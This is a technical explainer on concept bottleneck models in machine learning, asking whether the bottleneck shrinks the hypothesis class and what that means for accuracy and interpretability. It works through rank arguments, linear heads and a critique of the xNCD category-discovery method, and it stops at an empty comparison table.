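# Does a concept bottleneck restrict what a model can learn? Consequences for accuracy and explanation

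## What are a concept bottleneck and a hypothesis class?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first describes its input in terms a person would recognise, then makes its prediction from that description alone. A model for identifying birds might score each photograph for "yellow bill", "striped wings" and a hundred other properties, then predict the species using only those scores. Each of these named properties is a concept. A person can read the scores and see which of them led to the prediction, but the usual worry is that the description leaves something out. People often claim that the bottleneck shrinks the set of rules the model can express, and that this makes the model less accurate but easier to interpret. Whether this is true depends on design details that are often not clear from the name "bottleneck".

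Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on organising the concepts inside such models, traces the idea to attribute-based methods from 2009. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon outperformed those early systems. Koh and colleagues think the perceived trade-off between accuracy and the use of concepts dates from then. They tested this trade-off by building bottleneck models from modern networks, and these were about as accurate as standard models.

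### The architecture

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The inner function g, the concept encoder, turns an input x into K concept scores. The outer function f, the head, turns those scores into a final prediction. The prediction depends on x only through g(x). Any second path from x to the prediction is a side channel, and a model with one is no longer a pure bottleneck.

In practice the encoder usually has two parts. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the common arrangement: the lower layers of a pretrained network produce features, and a linear layer maps the features to concepts. Write φ(x) for the features, a list of d numbers, and W_c for the concept layer, a matrix with K rows and d columns. If the head is also a single matrix A, with one row for each of C classes, the model computes

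A W_c φ(x)

and a softmax turns the resulting C numbers, the logits, into probabilities. Each row of W_c acts as a detector for one concept. Each row of A holds the weights with which the concepts count for or against one class. The head need not be linear, though. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds but a small three-layer network for grading knee X-rays.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It defines a concept bottleneck model as one whose encoder passes the head the values of K such concepts and nothing else. This definition covers only the architecture, not where the concepts came from or how the model was trained. It excludes some of the original models, which pass the head raw concept logits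 that can be any real number. Kůr and colleagues put these in a wider family, concept embedding models, in which the head may receive a richer representation of each concept. Most of the literature uses "bottleneck" more loosely, for both kinds of model.

We call concepts exact when the head receives only the correct yes or no for each concept on a given input, and soft when it receives real numbers, such as probabilities or logits.

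The design also allows intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that one value and see the new grade. When the concept values are logits, no particular number means "yes", so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for a yes and to the 5th for a no.

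### Three ways to train it

Training needs examples with both concept labels and a final label. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts each, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Training reduces two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concept scores are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the final label.

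Independent training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs, while the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The head receives the encoder's predictions, including their errors, only at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that this scheme gives the closest match between concepts and their human meaning, but tends to perform worse because of the mismatch between training and use.

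Sequential training removes the mismatch by training the encoder first, exactly as before, and then training the head on the encoder's predictions. The head can therefore adapt to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong, while the task loss has no effect on the encoder.

In joint training it does. Both parts learn together, and the quantity to minimise is

task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ is a positive number that sets the weight on concept accuracy. As λ shrinks toward zero the concept labels stop mattering, and what remains is a standard network that happens to have a layer K units wide. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which came to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The choice has consequences for meaning as well as for accuracy.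 When they tried 0.01 on the X-rays, the scores drifted far enough from the named concepts that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

### Who labels the concepts

Radiologists assessed the concepts in the X-ray data. The bird attributes were noisier, and Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". Such a label describes the species and can be wrong about an individual photograph, so even human labels are not always exact concepts in the sense above.

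Labels of this kind are expensive, and most datasets lack them. The common substitute is a model trained on images and text together. The best known is CLIP, which maps images and phrases into the same vector space. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "yellow bill" serves as a score for that concept, so no one has to label the photograph.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline on this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. They removed phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name, and near-duplicates, then used CLIP to score every training image against every remaining phrase. They trained W_c on top of the features of an existing network so that each concept's scores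 rose and fell across the images in step with CLIP's, and dropped any concept whose match on held-out images fell below a cutoff. Finally, they kept the features and W_c fixed and fitted a sparse head, in which each class depends on only a few concepts, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The version for ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, used 4,505 concepts.

Every step varies between methods. Some skip the training of W_c and put the head directly on CLIP's similarity scores. Others use a yes-or-no label for each concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gets these labels for an image by prompting OWLv2, a detector that takes text queries, with the concepts that belong to the image's class. An expert can also supply the list of concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of a haematologist who defines the features of cell shape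 that matter for classifying blood cells, and argues that a good design should accept such lists.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine-made labels from several of these methods with human annotations on three datasets, using the same concept vocabulary for both. On some tasks, the machine-made labels differed noticeably from the experts', and models often made correct final predictions from poor concepts. It seems safest to read a CLIP-derived score for "yellow bill" as a measure of how closely the image matches that phrase. A high score will often, but not always, mean that the bill is yellow.

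### Hypothesis classes, partitions and two kinds of error

In learning theory, the "set of rules" that a bottleneck is said to shrink is called the hypothesis class. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a learner fixes this set of candidate rules before seeing any data, then uses the data to pick one. The book gives the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good, and who decides to consider only rules of the form "tasty if the fruit falls inside some rectangle of colour and softness". A neural network's hypothesis class is the set of all input-to-output rules it can express as its trainable parameters vary.

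A hypothesis class in this sense is a set of rules, however a model computes them. Doubling every entry of W_c and halving every entry of A changes the parameters but not the rule. This matters for arguments about interpretability because two models can compute the same rule, but only one in a way that a person can follow. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) allow for this difference in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* by treating their class as a set of representations of rules, so one representation of a classifier may count as interpretable and another may not.

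Sometimes only the predicted labels matter, not the probabilities behind them. A rule induces a partition of the inputs by grouping together those that receive the same predicted label. In novel category discovery, a model has labels for some categories and must sort unlabelled images into new ones, so the partition of those images is the result. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (Uddin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a concept bottleneck to this problem.

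The error of a trained model splits into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best rule in the hypothesis class, and estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a rule from limited data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that for a finite class, the bound on estimation error grows with the logarithm of the number of rules and falls as the training set grows. Removing rules from the class can never lower approximation error, and may raise it if the best rule is among those removed, but it can lower estimation error by leaving fewer ways to overfit. Dziugaite and colleagues apply this to interpretability, which they model as a requirement that the learner choose from a subset of the original class. Total error may rise or fall under this restriction, so even a proof that a bottleneck excludes rules would not establish whether it reduces accuracy.

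### What "restriction" can mean

Authors use "restriction" for quite different kinds of limits, and much of the disagreement about concept bottlenecks comes from confusing them.

The architecture sets limits that hold for every value of the trainable parameters. For example, a linear head that receives two yes-or-no concepts cannot pick out the birds that have exactly one of them, however long it is trained. Such limits are properties of the hypothesis class, and one can prove them mathematically.

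A training loss, such as a concept loss or one that pulls scores toward CLIP's, makes some rules more likely outcomes of training than others, but it doesn't change which rules the network can express. The joint model therefore has the same hypothesis class at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 100. One can also define a class by what training can produce, as Dziugaite and colleagues do when they consider the set of all classifiers that a given learning algorithm might output on any training sample. That set may be far smaller than the architecture allows, but it depends on the loss, its weight and the optimiser, so a diagram of the network is not enough to determine it.

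Freezing a component shrinks the hypothesis class by an amount that depends on what the frozen part contains. When Oikarinen and colleagues fit their head, the features and W_c no longer change, so the concept scores are fixed and the model can learn only rules that some matrix A can compute from them. If two birds have identical scores, no head can give them different labels, though an encoder still being trained might have learned to score them differently. The same limit applies in the second stage of sequential training.

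An argument about a model's architecture can easily turn into one about its training loss, as it does in Uddin and colleagues' work. They prove that a linear concept layer excludes some rules when there are fewer concepts than both features and categories. But they note that all their own experiments had more concepts than categories (131 and 10 in the smallest), so the layer excluded no rules there, and the interpretability depends on the training loss that aligns the concepts with CLIP.

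### A thousand birds

An invented dataset illustrates the dispute. It has 1,000 birds of two species and two yes-or-no concepts, "yellow bill" and "striped wings", with 250 birds for each of the four combinations of concept values.

| Yellow bill | Striped wings | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 250 |
| yes | no | 0 | 250 |
| no | yes | 0 | 250 |
| yes | yes | 150 | 100 |

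Every bird that lacks one or both properties belongs to species B. Among the 250 that have both, 150 are species A and 100 are species B, and only tail length distinguishes them. Tail length is visible in the photographs, but it is not one of the concepts. A rule that also uses tail length can label all 1,000 birds correctly.

Supporters hold that the bottleneck makes a model interpretable by construction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these models as constraining computation through predefined concepts and having built-in transparency. Uddin and colleagues go further, describing a "strict restriction" of the hypothesis class and calling the categories their method discovers "explainable by construction".

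Critics reply that the usual design imposes no bottleneck. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop the score from carrying other information, a problem known as leakage. In the bird example, the two sides disagree about whether a model can still separate the 150 from the 100 when its head receives only a score for "yellow bill" and a score for "striped wings".

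## Which decision rules are lost when concepts are exact?

If the two bird concepts are exact, the head receives the same two values, yes and yes, for all 250 birds with yellow bills and striped wings. It must therefore give them all the same label however it is trained, so it cannot separate the 150 from the 100.

The same reasoning works for any number of concepts. Let c(x) be the list of K yes-or-no values that describes input x, and call the set of all inputs with the same list a cell. There are at most 2^K cells. The head gives each list one label, and different lists can share a label. The bottleneck therefore excludes every rule that gives different labels to two inputs in the same cell, and no others unless the head is limited too. With C possible labels, at most C^(2^K) rules remain. For the birds, that is 2^4 = 16 rules, out of the 2^1000 ways to assign two species to 1,000 birds.

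Many cells are often empty. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same 112 attribute values, so the labels of their 200 species fill at most 200 of the roughly 5 × 10^33 possible cells. There are more than enough cells to separate the species, but a rule based only on these values cannot distinguish two species with the same list.

Having few concepts does limit a model when there are many classes, because a model with 2^K cells can predict at most 2^K different labels. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a task of this kind from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with yes-or-no attributes. They took eight attributes, made each of the 256 combinations a class, and supplied only six of the attributes as concepts. Six exact concepts give 64 cells, so any head can predict at most 64 of the 256 classes.

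All of this assumes that the concept values are correct and fixed. Almudévar and colleagues describe "hard" bottleneck models, in which the head receives the encoder's predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding still limits each model to at most 2^K cells, but training can move the cells' boundaries, which exact concept values would fix. For example, training might make the rounded score for "yellow bill" yes only for birds of species A, and the head could then label all 1,000 birds correctly.

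### The unavoidable loss in accuracy

Let p(y|x) be the probability that input x has label y. The best guess for x is the most probable label, and this guess is right with probability max_y p(y|x). Someone who knows only the concept values can do no better than max_y p(y|c). Averaged over all inputs, the difference is

E[max_y p(y|x)] − E[max_y p(y|c)]

Even a perfect head trained on unlimited data loses this much accuracy. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for any fixed transformation of the input, and exact concepts are one such transformation. The loss can't be negative because, within a cell, p(y|c) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs there, and the largest entry of an average is never more than the average of the largest entries.

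For the birds, three of the four cells contain only species B, so guessing B there is always right. In the fourth cell the best guess is species A, which is right for 150 of the 250 birds. The best accuracy from the concepts alone is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, while a model that also uses tail length can reach 1. The concepts still help, since using them makes 100 errors in 1,000 birds, while calling every bird species B would make 150.

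The loss is zero when the concepts determine the best label, meaning that a single label is a best guess for every input in a cell, however else those inputs differ. Rimanic and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformation that replaces each input with its most probable label. This discards almost everything about the input without reducing accuracy.

*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard for a set of yes-or-no questions about an input. The set is sufficient if any two inputs with identical answers have identical probabilities for every label. Suppose two photographs have identical answers, but one is 90% likely to show species A and the other is 60% likely. Species A is the best guess for both, so there is no loss in accuracy, but the head has to report the same probability for both. A difference like this would matter to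 a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

The loss also depends on which inputs occur. If the 100 birds of species B with both properties were removed, there would be no loss with the same two concepts. If the 250 birds were split evenly between the species, the loss would be 12.5%. A concept set that loses nothing in one hospital or forest may therefore lose something in another, although Rimanic and colleagues prove that the extra loss is small when the two populations are similar enough.

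This ceiling is easy to calculate in an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They drew three hidden numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and used the sign of each as a concept. The label was whether the first two numbers had a positive sum. Their signs agree half the time, and then they determine the label. When they disagree, both labels are equally likely given only the signs, so exact concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. A network without concepts reached 98.47%, while a bottleneck model with rounded concepts reached 77.77%. The excess over 75% could be chance, as the test set had only about 600 examples, or joint training may have shifted the encoder's boundaries slightly.

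On the CelebA task, the measured gap was much smaller than one might expect from the formula. If the eight attributes were independent and evenly split, each cell would hold four equally likely classes, and perfect knowledge of the six concepts would give 25% accuracy. The model with rounded concepts scored 24.23%, and the network without concepts scored only 26.80%. The formula compares the best possible classifiers, but an unrestricted network trained on small images and limited data can fall far short of the best possible accuracy.

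### Complete concept sets

A concept set that loses nothing is often called complete. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score:

(best accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of random guessing)

Yeh and colleagues designed the score for networks that are already trained. A function rebuilds the input to the network's later layers from the concept scores alone, and those layers then make the prediction as usual. The score is defined using the best such function, but Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to approximate it, so a measured score may be too low.

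They note that one can also score concepts against a dataset, without a model. Random guessing between two species is right half the time, so the bird concepts score (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. This score depends on the baseline. Calling every bird species B is right 85% of the time, and with that as the baseline, the score falls to one third.

Kůr and colleagues define completeness without a baseline, as the smallest error with which any function of the concepts can reproduce a model's outputs. Yeh and colleagues instead measure accuracy on the true labels, and the two measures can give different results. For example, a network that never learned to use tail length might call a bird species A whenever it has a yellow bill and striped wings. "Yellow bill" and "striped wings" are complete for that network, because they reproduce all its predictions, but they are incomplete for the task.

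Adding a concept splits each cell into at most two, so the best possible accuracy can't fall. Adding "long tail" would split the mixed cell into the 150 birds and the 100 and eliminate the loss, but a concept that is the same for all 250 wouldn't reduce it.

However, concepts are hard to judge one at a time. Yeh and colleagues give the example of m independent concepts, each true half the time, with a label that is yes when an odd number of them are true. With two concepts, this rule is called exclusive-or, and the label is yes when exactly one of them is true. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1. Removing any one of them leaves every remaining cell half yes and half no, so completeness drops to 0. Someone adding these concepts one by one would therefore see no benefit until the last.

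Real concept sets usually give less extreme results. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains one network with separate heads for the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on, ordered so that informative concepts that don't repeat each other come first. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 40.94% with 8 concepts, 71.80% with 32 and 73.20% with all 112. On LAD, a dataset with 256 attributes, it rose from 7.76% with 8 to 97.89% with all of them. These heads received real-valued scores, so the figures illustrate the effect of adding concepts but don't measure the loss from exact ones. Eight yes-or-no concepts allow 256 cells, more than the number of bird species, but having enough cells doesn't guarantee that they separate the species.

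Almudévar and colleagues state that in real-world tasks the concepts typically do not fully determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 bird attributes as an exception, yet their model with rounded concepts identified 67.11% of the birds correctly, against 73.41% for a network without concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) also reports that rounding substantially lowered the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model on the bird data. If the attributes do fully determine the label, shared cells can't explain these losses. A more likely cause is that the encoder makes mistakes, and rounding removes the information about which of its concept predictions were uncertain before they reach the head.

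### Rules that the head excludes

So far the head could be any function of the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish the limit that a concept set places on rules from inputs to labels from the limit that the head places on rules from concepts to labels. The total loss in accuracy is the sum of the two:

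- the loss from the concepts, E[max_y p(y|x)] − E[max_y p(y|c)]
- the loss from the head, E[max_y p(y|c)] minus the accuracy of the best rule that the head can express

Neither can be negative, and either can be zero without the other.

With two classes and two exact concepts c₁ and c₂, each 0 or 1, a linear head predicts yes when

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b > 0

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant. Exclusive-or requires a yes for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It also requires a no for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), so neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b can be positive. But these two also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would have to be positive and not positive at once. No choice of weights works.

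A linear head cannot represent exclusive-or because each concept always pushes the score in the same direction. A yellow bill adds w₁ to the score whatever the wings look like, but under exclusive-or it must count towards yes when the wings are plain and against it when they are striped.

Reversing every label gives the negation of exclusive-or, which a linear head cannot express for the same reason. It can express the other 14 of the 16 yes-or-no rules on two concepts. The share falls quickly with more concepts, to 104 of 256 rules on three and 1,882 of 65,536 on four. These counts are a poor guide to accuracy on a particular task. The best rule for the birds, "species A if both properties are present", is one of the 14, so a linear head loses no accuracy there and the whole 10% loss comes from the concepts.

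Exclusive-or is the reverse case, in which the concepts are complete but the head is inadequate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested it with random points in a square, using as concepts whether each coordinate was above one half. A network without concepts reached 99.33% accuracy, while a model with rounded concepts and a linear head reached 51.33%, about the same as guessing. The architecture accounts for only about half of this gap, because a linear head can express "yes if at least one concept is true", which is right for three of the four combinations of concept values and so for 75% of the points. The training loss probably accounts for most of the rest. Training minimises a loss on predicted probabilities, and when the four combinations are equally common, the linear head with the lowest such loss assigns 50% to every point.

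A more flexible head removes this restriction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider linearity an unrealistic assumption in many tasks, and their method uses a chain of yes-or-no questions in which each question depends on the earlier answers. The most flexible head would list a label for every cell, but with 112 concepts nobody could fill in or read the list.

Debot and Marra found the same problem in a task where models add two digits shown in images. The concepts determine the sum, yet models limited to linear rules on the concepts were very inaccurate unless they relied on a side channel. Suppose the concepts are statements such as "the first digit is 3", and the head decides separately whether each possible sum is correct. To recognise a sum of 7, it must accept 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but reject 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, which is exclusive-or again. A linear head that picks the sum with the highest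 score can avoid this. The true total t is a linear function of these concepts, so the head can give each candidate sum s the score 2st − s², which is highest when s = t.

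## When does a linear concept layer exclude rules?

Exact concepts exclude rules because they limit the number of possible inputs to the head. Most current models instead give the head real-valued scores, which a single matrix W_c computes from the features, so this counting argument no longer applies. Uddin and colleagues use linear algebra to argue that the bottleneck in xNCD, their method for sorting unlabelled images into new categories by their concept scores, excludes "a large family of unconstrained decision rules". Their mathematics is nearly right, but they omit a restriction that may matter more.

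### The rank argument

Uddin and colleagues compare two hypothesis classes. In the feature-space class, a matrix W with one row per category turns the features directly into logits, Wφ(x). In the concept-space class, the logits are A W_c φ(x). The product A W_c can serve as W, so every concept-space rule is also a feature-space rule.

The reverse can fail when there are few concepts. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either factor, so A W_c has rank at most K. An unrestricted W can have any rank up to min(C, d). If K is smaller than min(C, d), no choice of A and W_c can produce a W with rank above K, and Uddin and colleagues conclude that the concept-space class is strictly smaller.

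This last step moves from matrices to rules, and two different matrices can give the same rule because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds the same number, v·φ(x), to every logit, so the probabilities don't change.

One concept can be enough even when W has rank 2, contrary to the proposition. Suppose there are two species and two features, and W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from both rows leaves (1, −1) and (0, 0), which has rank 1. A single concept score, the first feature minus the second, gives the same probabilities as W when the head weights are 1 and 0. For a bird with feature values 3 and 1, the probability of the first species is 88% in both versions.

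The same trick works for any number of classes. Subtracting the average row from every row leaves rows that sum to zero, so at most C − 1 of them are independent, and no other shift gives a lower rank. With fixed features that span all d dimensions, a trainable concept layer therefore excludes rules only when

K < min(C − 1, d)

Training the encoder as well doesn't change this condition, as long as its features can span d dimensions. The logits of a model with K concepts vary across inputs in at most K independent directions, regardless of how the encoder computes its features.

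The same "minus one" appears in research on language models, where a matrix maps perhaps a thousand features to scores for tens of thousands of possible next words. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that d features cannot give the true probabilities in every context if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1. A classifier can rank its C classes in every possible order with C − 1 features, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022).

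The proof by Uddin and colleagues also has a smaller gap, because it ignores normalisation "for clarity". xNCD subtracts each concept's average from its score and divides by the standard deviation. The division only rescales the rows of W_c, but the subtraction adds a constant to each logit. The concept-space class is therefore a subset of the feature-space class only if the feature-space classifier can also add constants.

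### Concept counts and nonlinear heads in xNCD

xNCD trains in three stages. It starts with an ordinary image network, which learns to classify the known categories. It then learns W_c from CLIP's similarity scores for all the images, including the unlabelled ones. In the discovery stage, new heads take the concept scores as input and learn from both kinds of image. The labels for the unlabelled images come from the model's own predictions, adjusted so that each new category gets an equal share of every batch.

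Uddin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on CUB-200, the bird photographs described earlier. The feature counts below are for the standard versions of the networks they used.

| Dataset | Categories (C) | Concepts (K) | Features (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 131 | 512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 422 | 512 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 453 | 2,048 |

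In every row there are more than twice as many concepts as categories, so the rank argument excludes nothing, as Uddin and colleagues concede.

The proposition also assumes a linear head, but in xNCD only the head for known categories is linear. The heads for new categories are small nonlinear networks. xNCD trains five of them in parallel and predicts at test time with the one that has the lowest training loss.

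A nonlinear head can express rules that no linear classifier on the same features can. For example, a small network can assign an image to one category if a concept score s is above 1 or below −1, and to another category otherwise. A linear classifier separates two categories with one flat boundary, so it can't put both extremes on one side and the middle on the other. The method is meant for new categories, and its concept-space rules for them may therefore fall outside the set of linear classifiers on the features.

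A fairer comparison would allow a nonlinear head on both the concepts and the features. UNO, the main competing method that works directly on features, has one (Fini, Sangineto and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery*). For the new categories, UNO passes the features through a layer of 2,048 units and reduces them to 256 numbers before the final linear classifier.

With nonlinear heads, the condition no longer depends on the number of categories. A head that receives φ(x) can respond to the features along all d directions, but one that receives W_c φ(x) can respond along at most K. For example, a rule that depends on the length of the feature vector needs every direction. If the encoder is fixed, the concept layer therefore excludes rules whenever K is below d, as it is for all three datasets. Uddin and colleagues may have conceded too much here, although a trainable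 encoder could rearrange its features to recover much of what is lost.

### Frozen concept layers

Freezing the concept layer also restricts linear heads, in a way the proposition doesn't cover. Suppose φ and W_c are fixed and training can change only A. Each row of A W_c holds the weights that one class gives to the features, and it is a weighted sum of the rows of W_c. The set of all such sums is the row space of W_c. A head can therefore match a given set of class weight vectors only if they all lie in the row space, possibly after the same vector is added to each, since that addition doesn't change the softmax output.

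If W_c has rank below d, the model can't learn some rules even with two classes, again assuming that the features span all d dimensions. Two inputs whose features differ only in a direction orthogonal to every row of W_c have identical concept scores, so any head, linear or not, gives them the same output. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the concept layer geometrically, as a projection of the data onto the subspace that its weights span.

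The invented birds show how this differs from the rank argument. Each bird has three features, which record whether it has a yellow bill, striped wings and a long tail (1 for yes, 0 for no). If species A consists of the long-tailed birds among the 250 with both named properties (a yellow bill and striped wings), a linear classifier on the features can label all 1,000 birds correctly by choosing species A when the three features add up to more than 2.5.

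Now let the rows of W_c be (1, 0, 0) for "yellow bill" and (0, 1, 0) for "striped wings". With two concepts and two classes, the limit on rank excludes no linear classifier. But if W_c is frozen, tail length can't affect the scores, and accuracy can't exceed the 90% achievable with exact concepts. If W_c is trainable, its first row can become (1, 0, 1). The score labelled "yellow bill" then also rises with tail length, and a head that adds the two scores can again label every bird correctly.

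Freezing is common. For example, *CI-CBM* (2026) extends Oikarinen and colleagues' frozen design to models that learn new classes over time. How much freezing restricts the head depends on the number of concepts, K, and the number of features, d. Oikarinen and colleagues' bird model has 211 concepts on a ResNet-18 with 512 features, so at least 301 independent directions in feature space have no effect on its predictions.

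Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and only 2,048 features, so its W_c can have full rank. If it does, an unrestricted linear head on the concept scores could match any linear classifier on the features. This is possible even if the concepts are meaningless, since *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves the same result for a random W_c with at least d rows. The ImageNet model was still less accurate than the original network, at 71.95% against 76.13%. Sparsity probably explains part of the gap, because a sparse head directly on the features reached 74.35%.

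A frozen layer can do little harm if its concepts are well chosen. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) selected concepts whose CLIP text vectors together rebuilt the image features as closely as possible. They trained a linear classifier on the part of the features that the concepts accounted for and discarded the remainder. Their concept scores come from a sparse fit to each image instead of a fixed matrix, but the classifier still receives only what lies in the span of the concepts.

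The concept-based method averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full features. The largest drop was 1.8 percentage points, on images of skin tumours, while accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 points. This comparison is better evidence than most about whether concepts restrict a model, because the features were the same with and without them. Res-CBM, another concept-based method, averaged 83.39% with the same image encoder, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on how the concepts are chosen and scored.

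It isn't clear whether xNCD is restricted in this way, because Uddin and colleagues don't list which parameters they update in the discovery stage. They freeze the encoder while W_c learns from CLIP, but for discovery they load both components and write only "update parameters".

If the encoder and the concept layer W_c both stay frozen, the heads on CIFAR-10 can use at most 131 of 512 feature directions. That would be a strict restriction for any number of categories, which is stronger than the paper's proven result. If only W_c stays frozen, a flexible enough encoder can change its features to give the heads almost any scores.

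If training updates the whole model, as in UNO, W_c can change too. The paper's definition of the concept-space class fits this reading best, because it lets the encoder, the concept layer and the head all vary. The paper states that alignment with CLIP prevents the concept layer from drifting during discovery, but the loss it gives for that stage has no alignment term. On this reading, alignment sets only the initial value of W_c.

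### Probabilities and partitions

The rank argument applies to probabilities, but category discovery needs only the predicted labels. A narrow bottleneck excludes far fewer ways of dividing inputs into categories than ways of assigning probabilities to them.

With two concepts and C classes, where C is at least three, the C rows of A can lie at equal intervals around the unit circle. An input's two concept scores are a point in the same plane, at distance r from the centre. The logit of a class is r times the cosine of the angle between that point and the class's row, so each class has the largest logit in the sector around its row. An encoder that can learn to map each image to the right sector can therefore produce any partition of the images into C classes, even if C is 1,000 and the rank condition implies that rules are missing.

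Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this for language models in *Lost in Backpropagation*. They also show that the probability of the most probable class is unrestricted. Moving the point outward from the centre raises that probability from 1/C to as close to 1 as desired.

The excluded rules differ in the probabilities they give to classes other than the top choice. If twelve classes are arranged like the hours on a clock, an input whose top choice is 12 must have 11 or 1 as its second choice and 6 as its last. Grivas and colleagues count the possible rankings for four classes and two scores and find that only 12 of the 24 can occur. Each of the six pairs of classes ties along a line through the centre, and these six lines divide the plane into at most 12 sectors, each with one ranking. This would affect someone who wants a shortlist of likely species, but it would not affect top-choice accuracy.

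If a constant is added to each logit, even one concept score s is enough to distinguish any number of classes. When the classes are numbered with whole numbers and class k has the logit ks − k²/2, the model predicts the class whose number is closest to s. The encoder then only has to give each image a score close to its class number.

A poor choice of weights can make a class impossible to predict. In a model without bias terms, this happens when the class's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors. Grivas and colleagues searched for such classes in 150 public language and translation models, where each possible output token is a class. They found them in 13 translation models, and the affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy. Training usually seems to avoid the problem, even with far more classes than features.

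The preceding points depend on a trainable encoder. With fixed features, a narrow concept layer can also exclude partitions. For example, suppose there are two features, and three categories fill equal sectors of the plane. A single linear concept score is constant along parallel lines, and each line crosses at least two sectors, so no head can use that score to separate the categories.

Training can also fail to find a rule that the architecture allows. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about two billion parameters each. They split each model's output layer into a product of two matrices, the same form as A W_c but without named concepts. The width between the matrices ranged from 32 to 4,096, and the widest model matched the narrowest model's final loss with about a sixteenth of the training data.

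They also invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express the rule, but with 131,072 symbols, a model with 576 dimensions failed to learn it properly at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the error signal, which has one component per symbol and is mostly lost as it passes back through the narrow layer. xNCD should not have this problem, since it has more concepts than categories. A bottleneck with fifty concepts and thousands of classes might have it, even though it can express every partition.

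### The accuracy of xNCD

Uddin and colleagues treated 5 categories of CIFAR-10, 20 of CIFAR-100 and 30 of the bird species as new and withheld their labels. They scored the new categories by matching the discovered groups to the true categories in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. In the harder version of the test, the model must classify each image among all categories, with no indication of whether its category is known or new.

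In this version, xNCD reached 65.59% on the bird dataset. Uddin and colleagues ran no other method on that dataset, so we can't tell from this figure how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. On the other two datasets, xNCD can be compared with several methods that have no concept layer. *Divide and Conquer* (2022) introduced one of these, ComEx, which Uddin and colleagues leave out of their comparison. The method in *Semantic-Guided Novel Category Discovery* had the highest accuracy on both datasets, but it receives the names of the new categories, which makes the task easier.

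| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
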